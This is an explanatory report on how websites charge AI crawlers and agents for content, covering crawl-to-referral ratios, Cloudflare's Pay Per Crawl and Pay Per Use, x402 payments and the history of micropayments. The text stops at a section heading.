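# Charging AI agents for access to web content: effects on publishers and on the information agents use

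## How AI agents changed the exchange of pages for visitors

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task for a person, such as comparing insurance policies or collecting a month of court rulings on one point of tax law. Much of that work is finding and reading web pages. Since 2025, more and more websites have blocked agents, and some have begun to charge them for each page. People who get a page's contents from an agent have little reason to visit the page, and visits fund much of the web. Understanding the older arrangement between websites and machines makes it easier to judge whether the charges can replace that income and how they affect the information agents can reach.

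Search engines use crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, to build the index they consult when somebody types a query. Publishers let crawlers in for free because search engines sent them visitors. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* describes this as a bargain nearly thirty years old, in which sites made money from those visitors through advertisements and subscriptions. "Being discoverable and getting paid were the same thing," he writes. Conroy writes for Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20% of the web. Cloudflare supplies most of the measurements on this subject, but it also sells the tools that sites use to block crawlers and charge them, so its figures deserve extra scrutiny.

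No signed agreement governed the exchange of pages for visitors. Its only formal instrument was robots.txt, a type of text file introduced in 1994 in which a website says which crawlers may read it. A "User-agent" line names a crawler, and a "Disallow" line gives the addresses it should leave alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force, whose standard defines the file, says compliance is voluntary, and Cloudflare (2025) compares the file to a sign listing the rules at a swimming pool. A crawler that ignores the file still gets the page unless the site's server blocks it. In mid-2025 only about 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains had the file. These weaknesses did little harm while search engines and websites depended on each other. A search engine needed the goodwill of the sites it listed, and a site that blocked the engine disappeared from its results.

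### What training, search and agents send back

Machines now read pages for three main purposes, which differ in what the publisher gets. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, 2026) gives the definitions Cloudflare uses to sort crawlers.

A crawler that collects training data copies a page so that a model can learn from its text. Training preserves no link that could lead a reader back to the page, so the publisher gets nothing unless it has a contract with the AI company.

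In search, a crawler copies pages into an index before anyone asks a question. When someone does, the system fetches the relevant pages, a step called retrieval, and either lists them or has a model write an answer from them. The publisher gets a visit if the person follows a link.

An AI agent fetches a page while a person waits, and takes what the task needs. The person may see a citation, or only a table that doesn't show where its numbers came from. Any advertisement on the page reaches the agent instead of the person. Lee and Becker treat an advertisement as a sign that the owner wanted people to see the page. Cloudflare chose its defaults to match this view. For domains that join its network from 15 September 2026, it blocks training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements but allows search crawlers.

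Google uses one crawler, Googlebot, for both ordinary search and AI. A site can add an entry called Google-Extended to robots.txt to ask Google not to train on its pages, but Google's search engine now writes AI answers itself. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear complain in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that publishers therefore cannot easily appear in Google's results without also feeding its AI products. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and search, and sites have started to treat them differently. The *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), a monthly analysis of Cloudflare's public data by the search-marketing company SEOmator, covers 4,367 robots.txt files from popular domains. More of these files disallow OpenAI's training crawler than expressly allow it (639 to 363), but more allow its search crawler than disallow it (332 to 292).

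AI agents account for a small share of measured web traffic. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that automated traffic is more than half of what reaches the sites on its network, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. Most of the automated traffic is unrelated to AI. In SEOmator's figures for October 2026, people made 35.0% of requests, bots without an AI purpose 54.6%, AI bots 6.3%, and mixed crawlers such as Googlebot 4.0%. Training accounted for 43.8% of AI bot requests. Between January and October, search rose from 2.6% to 11.6% of them, and fetches triggered by a user rose from 2.2% to 3.9%. This last figure is probably too low, because an agent that drives an ordinary browser can look much like a person. Request counts are also a poor measure of harm to publishers. A training crawl copies a page, but a fetch for a live question may replace a visit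 that a person would otherwise have made at that moment.

### How often people still click

The best-known evidence that AI answers replace visits comes from search. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, used data from 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing throughout March. The records contained 68,879 distinct Google searches, which Pew had a scraping service rerun in April to see which produced an AI summary at the top of the page. About 18% did. Pew then looked at where each person went after searching.

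People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to search pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. They ended the browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% without.

Pew only observed these searches, and Google does not show summaries at random. A summary appeared on 53% of searches of ten words or more but on only 8% of searches of one or two words. People who type one word are often looking for a particular site and will click through to it, while people who type a whole question may want a single fact, which they might have read off the results page even without a summary. The fall from 15% to 9%, counting both kinds of link, therefore probably overstates the effect of the summaries. The 1% figure does not depend on this comparison, and it means that a publisher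 whose work Google summarises and cites can expect almost nobody to arrive through the citation.

Traffic counts provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025), Google sent news sites 9% fewer visits in March 2025 than in January, and 15% fewer in April. The drop coincided with Google's expansion of its summaries, which suggests a link but doesn't establish one.

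### Pages crawled for each visitor

The usual measure for AI companies other than Google is the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for every visitor its products send back. In *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, Belson and Rhea explain how Cloudflare computes it. The numerator counts requests for web pages from all of a company's crawlers, whether they fetch for training, search or a user. The denominator counts page visits whose "Referer" header names that company. Browsers use this header to name the site where the person clicked.

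Cloudflare's post of 1 July 2025 reported that OpenAI crawled 1,700 pages for every visitor it referred in June 2025, compared with 73,000 for Anthropic and about 14 for Google. Some press reports, such as the Kashmir Monitor's *Cloudflare unveils marketplace allowing websites to charge AI bots for content scraping*, give OpenAI's figure as 17,000, which has an extra zero. The monthly series that Cloudflare published that August gives 1,656 for OpenAI in June and no more than 2,217 for any month from January to July. Even a brief spike in March reached only about 3,700, according to Search Engine Land.

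The ratios have moved a great deal since. The table gives pages crawled per visitor sent back, from Cloudflare's monthly data.

| Company | June 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI | 1,656 | 1,308 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 71,283 | 47,778 | 484 |
| Perplexity | 201 | 111 | 4,049 |

Anthropic's ratio of pages crawled to visitors referred fell because the company added web search with clickable sources to its assistant, Claude, in 2025, and Claude began sending visitors to websites. A company that only trains models will have a very high ratio even if it crawls little, because training crawlers don't send visitors to the sites they crawl. Perplexity's answers have always linked to sources, but its ratio rose when its crawling grew faster than its referrals.

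OpenAI's October ratio is partly an artefact of measurement. It more than doubled from 340 in September, and SEOmator traced most of the increase to ChatGPT's links, which had stopped passing the header that Cloudflare uses to count referrals. On SEOmator's own site, where a tag in the link also identifies visitors from ChatGPT, about half of these visitors carried the header in mid-September and almost none did by mid-October, while their number grew. This evidence comes from one site, but the problem is general. Belson and Rhea acknowledge that visits from Claude's app also carry no header, and that the ratios may be too high by an unknown amount. PPC Land's *Crawl to referral ratio*, a trade-press explainer, concludes that every published ratio is an upper bound. The date of a figure matters as much as the method. Forrester's *Everyone Is Quoting The Same Number And Getting Different Answers*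 (2026) describes figures for this metric, all from the same source, that differ by a factor of 30.

Only a very large undercount of visitors could bring the AI companies' ratios of pages crawled to visitors sent close to Google's. If half of ChatGPT's visitors went uncounted across Cloudflare's whole network in September, as on SEOmator's site, the true ratio was about 170, still some 45 times Google's. For Anthropic to match Google in October, Cloudflare would have had to miss more than 99 of every 100 visitors that Claude sent. Anthropic's ratio improved about 99-fold between January and October 2026, yet Claude accounted for only 0.40% of the referrals that Cloudflare tracked in October, compared with 91.19% for Google.

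Cloudflare's figures for Google conflict. Matthew Prince, its chief executive, said in May 2025 that a decade earlier Google had crawled two pages for each visitor it sent to a site, and that it now crawled fifteen. Cloudflare's published data put the ratio at 3.8 in January 2025, 22.5 that April and 3.8 again in October 2026. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare has never reconciled the two accounts. The claim that Google has abandoned the exchange of pages for visitors therefore rests on the click studies and referral counts, not on this ratio.

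### Why pages are hard to sell

If visitors stop coming, the obvious remedy is to charge whoever reads the page, but information is unusually difficult to sell. A newspaper may spend weeks on an investigation, while each extra copy costs almost nothing. A price equal to the cost of one more copy would be close to zero and would never repay the investigation. Any higher price turns away readers who would have benefited from the page, even though serving them would cost almost nothing. That small cost still matters to some sites. PatronView, a donor database that PPC Land mentions, recorded about 117,000 requests a day from Amazon's crawler before blocking it.

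Suppose 10,000 people, or agents working for them, could use an article, and its value to each is spread evenly between zero and 20 cents. If the publisher gives the article away, readers get $1,000 of value and the publisher earns nothing. The single price that brings in the most money is 10 cents. At that price, half of the readers pay, the publisher collects $500, and the other half miss out on $250 of value that the publisher could have provided at no extra cost.

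If the article cost $400 to produce, a price of about five and a half cents recovers that cost but turns away more than a quarter of the readers. If it cost $700, it was worth writing because readers value it at $1,000, but no single price can recover the cost.

Advertising avoided this problem because readers who would not have spent a cent on the article could still help fund it by seeing the ads. The publisher did not need to know what the article was worth to each reader, and nobody had to pay to read it. An agent breaks this arrangement because it does the reading and does not give ads the attention that advertisers pay for. That leaves charging money, which has both of the failures in the example unless somebody designs the charge to avoid them.

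Charging for pages might be easier when the readers are machines. Machines can pay sums too small for a person to bother with, and a few large companies account for much of their reading. But those companies' products answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, so if one company declines to buy a page, that page may disappear from a great many answers at once. It is unclear whether charging machines can pay for new work without closing off too much of what already exists.

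There are three main proposals for whether and how AI companies and their agents should pay to read web pages. The first would let each site set its own price for access, which a machine would pay or go elsewhere. Cloudflare offered publishers this option in *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025). The second is a pooled licence, under which AI companies would pay one fee for the work of many publishers and the money would be divided by a rule, so no page would have its own price when a machine opens it. The third would let an agent read for free whatever the person using it may read. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) defends this principle, but with limits on how fast agents may fetch pages and paid tiers for some uses.

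## How a website charges an AI agent

To charge an AI agent, a website's server has to quote a price and arrange payment before sending the page. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl does this by identifying the crawler and billing its operator later. The x402 protocol puts the payment inside the request, so the seller doesn't need to know who the buyer is.

### One paid fetch in Pay Per Crawl

A crawler usually identifies itself with a user-agent string, a line of text that contains its name. Any program can send the same line, so a billing system that relied on it would let one company crawl at another's expense. Pay Per Crawl therefore requires Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under which crawlers sign their requests.

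The crawler's operator generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one secret, publishes the public one in an online directory and registers that directory with Cloudflare. The crawler signs every request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site, a one-off random value and an expiry time, which is one hour after signing in Cloudflare's sample request. Cloudflare checks the signature against the public key. Nobody without the private key can forge a signature, and one copied from a request to one site fails on another. In December 2025, Cloudflare tightened the scheme by requiring the signature to also cover the crawler's price offer, so that nobody can alter the offer in transit (Cloudflare, 2025).

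The site's owner decides for each crawler whether to admit it for free, block it or charge it. If a crawler that must pay requests a page without offering money, the server withholds the page and returns the status code 402, "Payment Required". The web's designers reserved this code long ago, but hardly anyone used it. The reply also includes a header, a labelled line of data, that gives the price. For a price of one cent, the header in Cloudflare's documentation is "crawler-price: USD 0.01".

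The crawler can then repeat the request with a crawler-exact-price header, which gives the same amount and commits the operator to paying it. Or it can include crawler-max-price in its first request, which may avoid a second. If it offers up to five cents for a one-cent page, it gets the page and its operator owes one cent. If the page costs eight cents, the crawler gets a 402 reply with the price.

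The response that delivers the page includes the amount charged in a header called crawler-charged, and Cloudflare records the charge. Failed requests are free. According to Cloudflare's *FAQs*, the operator has to track its crawler's spending and enforce any limit itself. Each month, Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the operators and pays the publishers. A publisher can match each charge to a request in its own logs, but according to Cloudflare's *Manage payouts*, the dashboard doesn't show how much Cloudflare currently owes it, so it has to ask Cloudflare's staff.

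An owner may also set a price for a crawler whose operator has no billing arrangement with Cloudflare. The crawler cannot pay, so it is blocked, but its operator learns that the site would be willing to sell access. Cloudflare announced in the same December update that operators of verified crawlers can download a list of the sites that charge. They can use the list to plan and budget their crawls, or to exclude every site that charges without requesting a single page.

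At launch, a site had one price for every page and every crawler it charged, so crawling a two-paragraph brief cost as much as crawling an article based on a year's investigation. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, reports that owners can now vary the price by content, with a minimum of a tenth of a cent.

### Paying inside the request with x402

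Pay Per Crawl works only for operators that have registered in advance. Under x402, an agent can buy a page on its first visit to a site. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper) describes the exchange. When the agent requests a page, the server returns a 402 reply with the price, the form of money it accepts and the address to pay. The agent pays and repeats the request with proof of payment. A third party called a facilitator checks the proof, and the server delivers the page.

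Agents usually pay in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer pegs it to a currency. The most common is USDC, which tracks the dollar. Stablecoins move on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single bank runs. According to Lohe and colleagues, a transfer there settles in under a second for a fraction of a cent, and the buyer cannot reverse it. The money goes straight to the seller's digital wallet, so the seller doesn't wait for a monthly payout.

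Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, launched its own version on 15 June 2026. According to AWS's *AI traffic monetization*, the agent first submits a signed authorization for the payment. AWS verifies the authorization and fetches the page from the site. A facilitator then moves the money on the blockchain, and AWS delivers the page. This order means the seller is paid before the agent receives the page, and the agent need not pay for a page that fails to load. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, runs one of the facilitators. The Block's *Coinbase, AWS enable publishers on CloudFront and WAF to charge AI agents* adds that the service can settle payments in batches, which suits an agent that makes many tiny payments.

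When a site sells to strangers, a wallet address doesn't show what the buyer intends to do with a page. The same payment might be for answering one person's question or for adding the page to a training set. Sellers can ask buyers to identify themselves as well as pay. AWS lets owners set prices by section of the site, category of bot and how thoroughly the bot has verified its identity, according to its news blog. Cloudflare's planned system can also require a Web Bot Auth signature. Cloudflare's Matthew Prince expects that sites may charge agents less if they explain their visits, according to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*.

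### What is running, and who pays

Amazon's version is the most widely available. Any customer of CloudFront, Amazon's network for delivering websites, can switch it on, and AWS charges nothing beyond the usual price of its firewall. The firewall checks each request against the site owner's rules in order of priority. According to AWS's *How AI traffic monetization works*, the agent gets the 402 reply if its request matches a rule with the action "Monetize".

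Cloudflare's counterpart is the Monetization Gateway, for which it opened a waiting list in July 2026. It lets site owners charge any caller, not just crawlers, for any resource, including articles, databases and software tools that agents use. An owner could charge one cent for every request to one part of a site, or show non-subscribers a price instead of an "Unauthorized" reply, so that an agent without a subscription could buy a single article. Pay Per Crawl has no equivalent for unregistered agents.

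Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) dates the first test, a closed beta for sellers in the United States, to 30 September. The sellers Cloudflare named were its own AI Gateway, the search company Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits, a social network for investors. They charge agents for tokens (the units of text by which AI companies bill for model output), data services and tools. None of the three is a newspaper, so their sales are evidence that agents can buy software services but little evidence of whether agents will buy journalism.

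To pay over x402, an agent needs a wallet that holds the right token. Cloudflare announced a wallet for agents later in July 2026. Customers could reserve a username immediately, and payments were to be added afterwards.

TollBit, a start-up, offered publishers a gate for charging bots before Cloudflare did. The gate sends a bot to a page where it can pay the site's price or leave. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) cites the company's claim that more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed the gate. That figure counts only sellers, and a site earns nothing from the gate until a bot pays.

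Much less is public about the buyers. Pay Per Crawl was still in closed beta in November 2026, sixteen months after its launch, and Rijo notes that Cloudflare had not named any crawler that pays through it. Cloudflare also does not publish the share of payments it keeps. None of these systems can force a bot to pay, since a bot that is asked for payment can leave or return disguised as a person's browser.

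### Four events that can trigger payment

All of these systems charge when a machine fetches something, but a publisher could sell on other terms. Prebid, the organisation behind widely used open-source software for advertising auctions, published a guide to the alternatives on 2 November 2026. In it, Anton Nashkerskyi of Sigma Software and Krish Arvapally of Dappier sort payments by who pays and what triggers the charge.

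| Model | What triggers payment | Who can check it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per access | A machine fetches a page | The publisher, from its own logs | One fetch can serve any number of answers |
| Pay per use | A permitted use, such as a summary | Chiefly the buyer, which knows its own uses | The publisher cannot see uses of a stored copy |
| Revenue share | The AI product earns money | The AI company, which measures each publisher's contribution | Income depends on the product's sales and on that measure |
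| Direct deal | A contract between publisher and AI company | Both sides, as far as the contract allows | The deals go mostly to the largest groups |

In August 2025, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, announced that it would share revenue from Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription, with publishers. Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025) describes a pool of 80% of the income, which Perplexity would divide among publishers in proportion to the traffic their content drives. With 100,000 subscribers, the pool would be $400,000 a month, and a publisher responsible for 1% of the traffic would get $4,000. If every subscriber read twice as much the next month, the publisher would still get $4,000. A revenue share protects the buyer from an unexpected bill, but the publisher earns less if the product sells badly.

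Some arrangements mix these models. The Internet Licensing Collective, for example, pays publishers for content used in AI search under a collective licence (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

A direct deal is the only one of the four methods that doesn't require measuring usage, because the AI company owes a fixed fee however many articles it reads. An AI company pays for what a page contributes to its product, but a publisher can see only that the page was fetched.

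### One page at two prices

An AI company's system might consult a newspaper's guide to a change in tax law for 4,000 questions in a thirty-day month. According to research by the marketing-software company AirOps, which Pachal cites, about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves makes it into its final answers. At that rate, the guide would appear in 600 answers. The table compares a price of one cent per fetch with one cent per answer that includes the guide.

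| How the company handles the page | Fetches | Income per fetch | Income per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches it once and keeps the copy | 1 | $0.01 | $6.00 |
| Fetches a new copy every day | 30 | $0.30 | $6.00 |
| Fetches it again for every question | 4,000 | $40.00 | $6.00 |

Users get 600 answers based on the guide in every case, but under per-fetch pricing the newspaper's income varies 4,000-fold depending on how the buyer chooses to store the guide. The newspaper cannot solve this by raising its price. To earn $6 from the company that keeps one copy, it would have to charge $6 per fetch, and no agent reading the guide once for one person would pay that.

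If a page gets *F* fetches and appears in *U* answers, a price of *p* per fetch brings in as much as a price of *pF*/*U* per answer. For the company that fetches every time, one cent per fetch equals 6.7 cents per answer, because the company also pays for the 3,400 fetches where the guide did not appear in the answer. For the company that keeps one copy, one cent per fetch equals less than two thousandths of a cent per answer.

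An AI agent doing a single task is closer to the company that fetches every time. It reads the page for one person, so counting fetches comes close to counting readers, and the publisher loses little revenue to stored copies. Pay per access therefore fits agents better than indexes. But the agent has to pay before it can tell whether a page will help. If it opens 20 pages at a cent each and uses three, it pays 20 cents, whereas a per-use price would let it look at all 20 and pay for only three. Pay per access therefore discourages an agent from checking one more source.

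Charging AI agents for access also gives companies that store copies of web pages a reason to keep them as long as possible. An old copy can make an answer about ticket prices or court dates wrong, though it does no harm when the question is about the Roman Republic.

However, AI crawlers do return to pages they have already read. Anthony Katsur, who heads the IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for digital advertising, told AdExchanger that people wrongly assume a crawler reads a page only once. AdExchanger still concluded that a handful of repeat visits cannot match what publishers used to earn from human visits.

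Conroy reports that more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to fetching pages that have not changed. Publishers would earn money from these fetches under per-fetch pricing, but Cloudflare is trying to eliminate them. It has started a research programme to give answer engines signals about which pages are fresh, and Southern reports that OpenAI already pays for such signals. A million fetches at the minimum price bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its share. If half of them were for unchanged pages, good signals would cut that to $500. The real loss could be larger or smaller, since Cloudflare's estimate covers all well-behaved bots, not just those that pay. The publisher would also spend less on serving pages, but the lost income, at a tenth of a cent per fetch, would probably exceed the savings.

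### Moving the charge from the fetch to the use

Cloudflare drew a similar conclusion about its own product. In July 2026 Conroy called crawling "a crude measure of value" and announced that the company would start changing Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use. AI companies would bring their own payment models, and Cloudflare would connect these companies with the sites on its network. He described the change as an experiment and named two partners.

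Ceramic.ai pays a publisher when its content appears in Ceramic's search results. Ceramic can count appearances from its own records. It also gives publishers the most common queries that led to their pages, the snippet of text it showed and the page's average position in the results, none of which are in the publishers' server logs. But a page can appear in the results without helping with an answer, so prices "per use" are comparable only when "use" means the same event in each. If the tax guide appeared in the results for all 4,000 questions, Ceramic's rule would count 4,000 events, whereas a rule based on final answers would count 600.

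You.com, an AI search company, has a different trial in which an agent can buy a piece of premium content when it needs it, without committing in advance. Conroy presents this as another form of Pay Per Use, but it looks closer to pay per access under Prebid's definitions. One practical advantage is that the buyer and seller can both record each sale.

Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced the beta version on 30 September. AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles billing, payouts and reports to publishers. Lara Cohen, a Cloudflare vice-president, told Pachal that it plans to notify publishers of interested buyers so that publishers can accept, refuse or negotiate a sale.

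The weak point of pay per use is that the company that owes the money also counts the uses. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, describes the scheme as paying for the uses "that buyers report". Cloudflare can see fetches because it sits in front of the publisher's site. But when a model writes an answer from a stored copy, that happens on the AI company's computers and doesn't appear in Cloudflare's logs. An auditor also can't infer much from a page that a company fetched but never reported using, because most retrieved pages aren't used in the final answer anyway. Unless the AI company opened its records to inspection, outsiders couldn't tell honest reports from moderately dishonest ones.

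Microsoft is testing a similar model in its Publisher Content Marketplace, and Google has a pilot for its AI answers. Pachal groups both with Cloudflare's scheme because all three pay when content contributes to an answer. Southern (2026) compares them in *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* and describes differences in how they pay, how much control they leave site owners and what they report. All three depend on measuring contribution, which only the company that runs the model can do.

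The IAB Tech Lab wants an industry standard under which AI companies would pay publishers per query. Under its Content Monetization Protocol, a publisher would get money each time one of its stories informs a response, according to AdExchanger's *Will AI Companies Pay Publishers?*. The standard would have to define "informs", which could spare publishers from negotiating a new definition with every buyer. The easiest test is whether the answer cites the page, but citations leave out much of what informs an answer. A study of 1.4 million prompts by the search-marketing company Ahrefs found that ChatGPT relies heavily on the discussion site Reddit to understand topics and rarely credits it. Payment by citation would therefore earn Reddit little, however much its users' posts shaped the answers.

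Some people in the industry would go further and pay by value, meaning how much a page contributed to the answer and how much the question was worth to the AI company. In Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?*, Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for independent publishers, calls this the most complicated model and by far the best. An AI company might earn far more from a question about retirement accounts than from one about the height of a mountain, so it would pay more for a page that helped answer it. Bannister compares the idea to the way music-rights societies pay songwriters. Paying by value would align the publisher's income with the AI company's, but it requires two numbers that publishers cannot observe, while pay per use requires only one such number.

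Pay per use also leaves out pages that an AI company has fetched and stored but not yet used. Pachal argues that these pages have value too, because they may be needed for later questions. In his view, a company answering a single question will want to pay only for what it uses, but a company building the index behind the answer benefits from having as many pages as possible and should pay for that collection. His argument is strongest for resellers, which crawl the web and sell the text to AI developers, already billing them for each request. One reseller, Exa, charges $1 per 1,000 pages of full text, or a tenth of a cent per page, which is also the lowest price a publisher can set in Pay Per Crawl. A reseller that paid a publisher this minimum for one fetch would recover the money the first time it sold the page and owe the publisher nothing for later sales of the same copy.

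## Why small payments failed before, and the case that machines will pay

Pay per access revives the idea of selling things for a few cents or less, amounts too small for an ordinary card payment. Companies have tried to build businesses on such sales since the mid-1990s, usually under the name "micropayments", and nearly all of them failed or changed course. Supporters of the new systems think this happened because the buyers were people, and that machines will be better customers. Whether they are right depends on why the earlier systems failed, and critics gave several quite different reasons.

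### From DigiCash to Blendle

The cryptographer David Chaum founded DigiCash to issue eCash, digital money that a bank could verify without learning where a customer had spent it. The internet provider EUnet Finland tried it for small payments. Helsingius (2026), who took part in the trial, recalls in *History of the Economics of the Internet?* that traditional banks resisted it. Users and publishers found it too much trouble when advertising could pay for content. DigiCash filed for bankruptcy in November 1998, according to *Micropayments and the Future of the Web*, a student paper from that year.

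The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation developed MilliCent, a system that let users buy a block of credit from a broker and spend it in amounts as small as a tenth of a cent, which is also the lowest price in Pay Per Crawl today. By early 1999 MilliCent had been through a nine-month test but had not launched. David Rosenthal recounts this history in *MilliCent* (2021) on DSHR's Blog and repeats two of the optimistic forecasts from the time. The web-design expert Jakob Nielsen thought that most sites without ordinary products to sell would adopt micropayments within two years, and Nicholas Negroponte expected revenues of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

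In 2003, BitPass made another attempt at small payments, using prepaid accounts. Its best-known seller was the comics artist Scott McCloud, who charged 25 cents for a comic. According to *Comics and Convergence Part Four* (2006), on Henry Jenkins's blog, filmmakers, rock groups and game makers had joined by early 2005, but McCloud conceded in 2006 that micropayments had not caught on as he had hoped.

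The closest precedent for selling journalism by the page is Blendle, a Dutch company that sold single articles from newspapers and magazines in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. In 2019, five years after its launch, it announced it would move from single articles to subscriptions.

Past failures don't prove that the next attempt will fail. *Past Is No Prologue for Micropayments*, a 2004 ClickZ column, made this point by recalling that Einstein saw no sign in 1932 that nuclear energy would ever be obtainable. But the comparison helps only if something relevant has changed since the failures, so each explanation for them needs to be tested.

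### Fees larger than the payment

Card networks charge sellers a fee on every sale that can exceed a small payment. *The Nuts and Bolts of Micropayments* (2017), a survey of the technology, gives average fees in Britain in 2014 of 14 pence for a debit card and 81.5 pence for a credit card. A publisher that sold an article for five pence would have lost nine pence on each debit-card sale.

Lohe and colleagues at Cloudflare blame these costs for the absence of tiny sales to unknown buyers, and they propose stablecoins as the remedy. Satoshi Nakamoto made a similar case for Bitcoin in 2009, arguing that banks' overheads made micropayments impossible. But by September 2021, Rosenthal notes on DSHR's Blog, the average Bitcoin transaction fee was about $3.56, after a spike to $60 that April. Stablecoin transfers over x402 cost far less, at a fraction of a cent, but even a fee of a twentieth of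 a cent would take half the price of a page sold for a tenth of a cent. The cheapest pages therefore still need a system that combines many purchases into one payment.

Adding up small purchases and billing for them later is an old technique, and the objections to micropayments apply less directly to it. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, one of the main critics of micropayments, counts only systems in which money changes hands at the moment of purchase. His definition in *The case against micropayments* (2003) excludes electricity meters, which record tiny purchases that the supplier bills for later. By this definition, x402 is a micropayment system and Pay Per Crawl is a meter. Odlyzko expected subscriptions to beat both.

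The technical case for the new systems is sound, but high fees probably weren't why the old ones failed. Odlyzko thought in 2003 that the available schemes were already cheap and secure enough but lacked a convincing business case. Axios' *The micropayments mirage* (2021) attributes their failure to the size of the payments, which are too small to matter to most creators even when added up. Its example is Spotify, which divides subscription fees into tiny payments to musicians, few of whom earn much.

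### The effort of deciding

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, looked for a cause of failure that cheaper technology could not remove. In a paper he presented in Berlin in 1999, according to his blog, Unenumerated (2006), he assumed that payments cost nothing to make and asked what burden would remain for the customer. He called this burden the mental transaction cost.

Szabo's *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* traces mental transaction costs to three sources. Customers don't know how much money they will have later or what else they will want to spend it on. They can rarely observe the quality they care about, so they judge an apple's taste by its colour. Deciding also takes work, because they have to compare the purchase with everything else the money could buy. For a page that costs a cent, this work can easily outweigh the price, since at $18 an hour two seconds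 of someone's time is worth a cent.

The writer Clay Shirky made the same point in 2000, in a passage reproduced by the policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2006). He saw a contradiction in micropayments, which must be large enough to be worth collecting but small enough that buyers approve them without thinking. He thought buyers would do that only if the price were zero.

When Shirky repeated the argument in a 2003 essay, the educational technologist Stephen Downes replied in *Fame vs Fortune* (2003), on Downes.ca, that if small decisions are the barrier, a successful system will automate them. Lohe and colleagues now make Downes's argument for AI agents, saying that an agent can make thousands of tiny payments that a person could not reasonably approve one by one.

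Szabo had anticipated the argument and gave two reasons to doubt it. One was that people could not tell software what they wanted, because many of their preferences are tacit and they discover them only when they see the goods. Language models have greatly weakened this objection, since a user can describe a task in ordinary sentences and the agent can judge whether a page is relevant. Buying a page for a task is also easier to delegate than buying a novel the user will enjoy, because the agent can check the page against the task.

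The other reason holds up better today. Someone else programs the software, so the customer can't easily tell whose interests it serves. A user who sets a budget of $5 a month replaces up to 500 decisions about one-cent pages with a single decision, but then has little idea whether the agent spent the money well. An AI company that had a financial arrangement with some publishers could have its agents favour them, and the user would see only the total spent.

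An itemised bill wouldn't help much. Szabo points out that a summary allows "salami frauds", in which a seller spreads small false charges over many customers, while a complete statement is too long to read. If an agent buys 400 one-cent pages a month and a tenth of them are useless, the user loses 40 cents and has no reason to investigate. A million such users would lose $400,000 a month. A second program could check the bill, but it would have to judge whether each page was worth buying, which is harder than checking arithmetic.

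Deciding whether to buy costs a machine a little too, because it takes computation. If an agent generates 500 tokens while it considers a purchase, and tokens cost $10 per million, the decision costs half a cent, or five times the lowest price in Pay Per Crawl. At such prices, an agent does better to follow a simple rule, such as buying anything relevant that costs less than a cent, than to think about each page. But a seller who guesses the threshold can set the price just below it, whatever the page is worth.

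### The preference for flat rates

People often prefer a fixed monthly price even when paying by use would cost them less. Odlyzko cites evidence from the pricing of local telephone calls about a century ago and from large experiments by the Bell System in the 1970s. He also describes America Online (AOL), which charged by the hour for internet access until 1996. One member complained to its head, Steve Case, that hourly pricing cheated her. Case found that she would pay more under a flat price of $19.95 a month, but when he told her, she said she didn't care. AOL switched to flat pricing in the autumn of 1996, and the average subscriber's time online tripled over the next year.

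Odlyzko's rule of thumb is that switching from metered to flat pricing raises use by 50 to 200 percent. In trials with libraries in the late 1990s, the scientific publisher Elsevier found that readers held back or worried about using up a budget when it charged by the article.

Lohe and colleagues argue that flat pricing doesn't suit agents, because one agent can do the work of a whole team at all hours, so a fixed fee bears no relation to what it consumes. This explains why sellers would want to charge by use, but it doesn't show that buyers will accept it. Szabo's analysis suggests that buyers may resist such charges more strongly when agents act for them. He describes a flat fee as a kind of insurance against unpredictable bills. He adds that it protects customers who delegate their purchasing, because a representative who overuses the service costs them nothing extra. A flat fee would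 protect customers in the same way when their agents open pages unsupervised.

A spending cap gives some of the same protection. Szabo compares it to a prepaid phone card, which limits the loss but stops working when the money runs out, perhaps in the middle of a task.

Agents don't dislike metered prices, but the company that pays for their reading has a budget. Perplexity's Comet Plus subscription costs $5 a month, which 500 fetches at a cent each would use up. The company can cut back, as Elsevier's readers did. If agents followed Odlyzko's rule, they would read between a third and two-thirds as much under metered prices as under flat ones. The rule comes from human behaviour, so the size of the effect for agents is unknown, but its direction is easy to predict, because a company that sells answers at a fixed price and buys pages one at a time earns more when its agents check fewer sources.

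### Free substitutes

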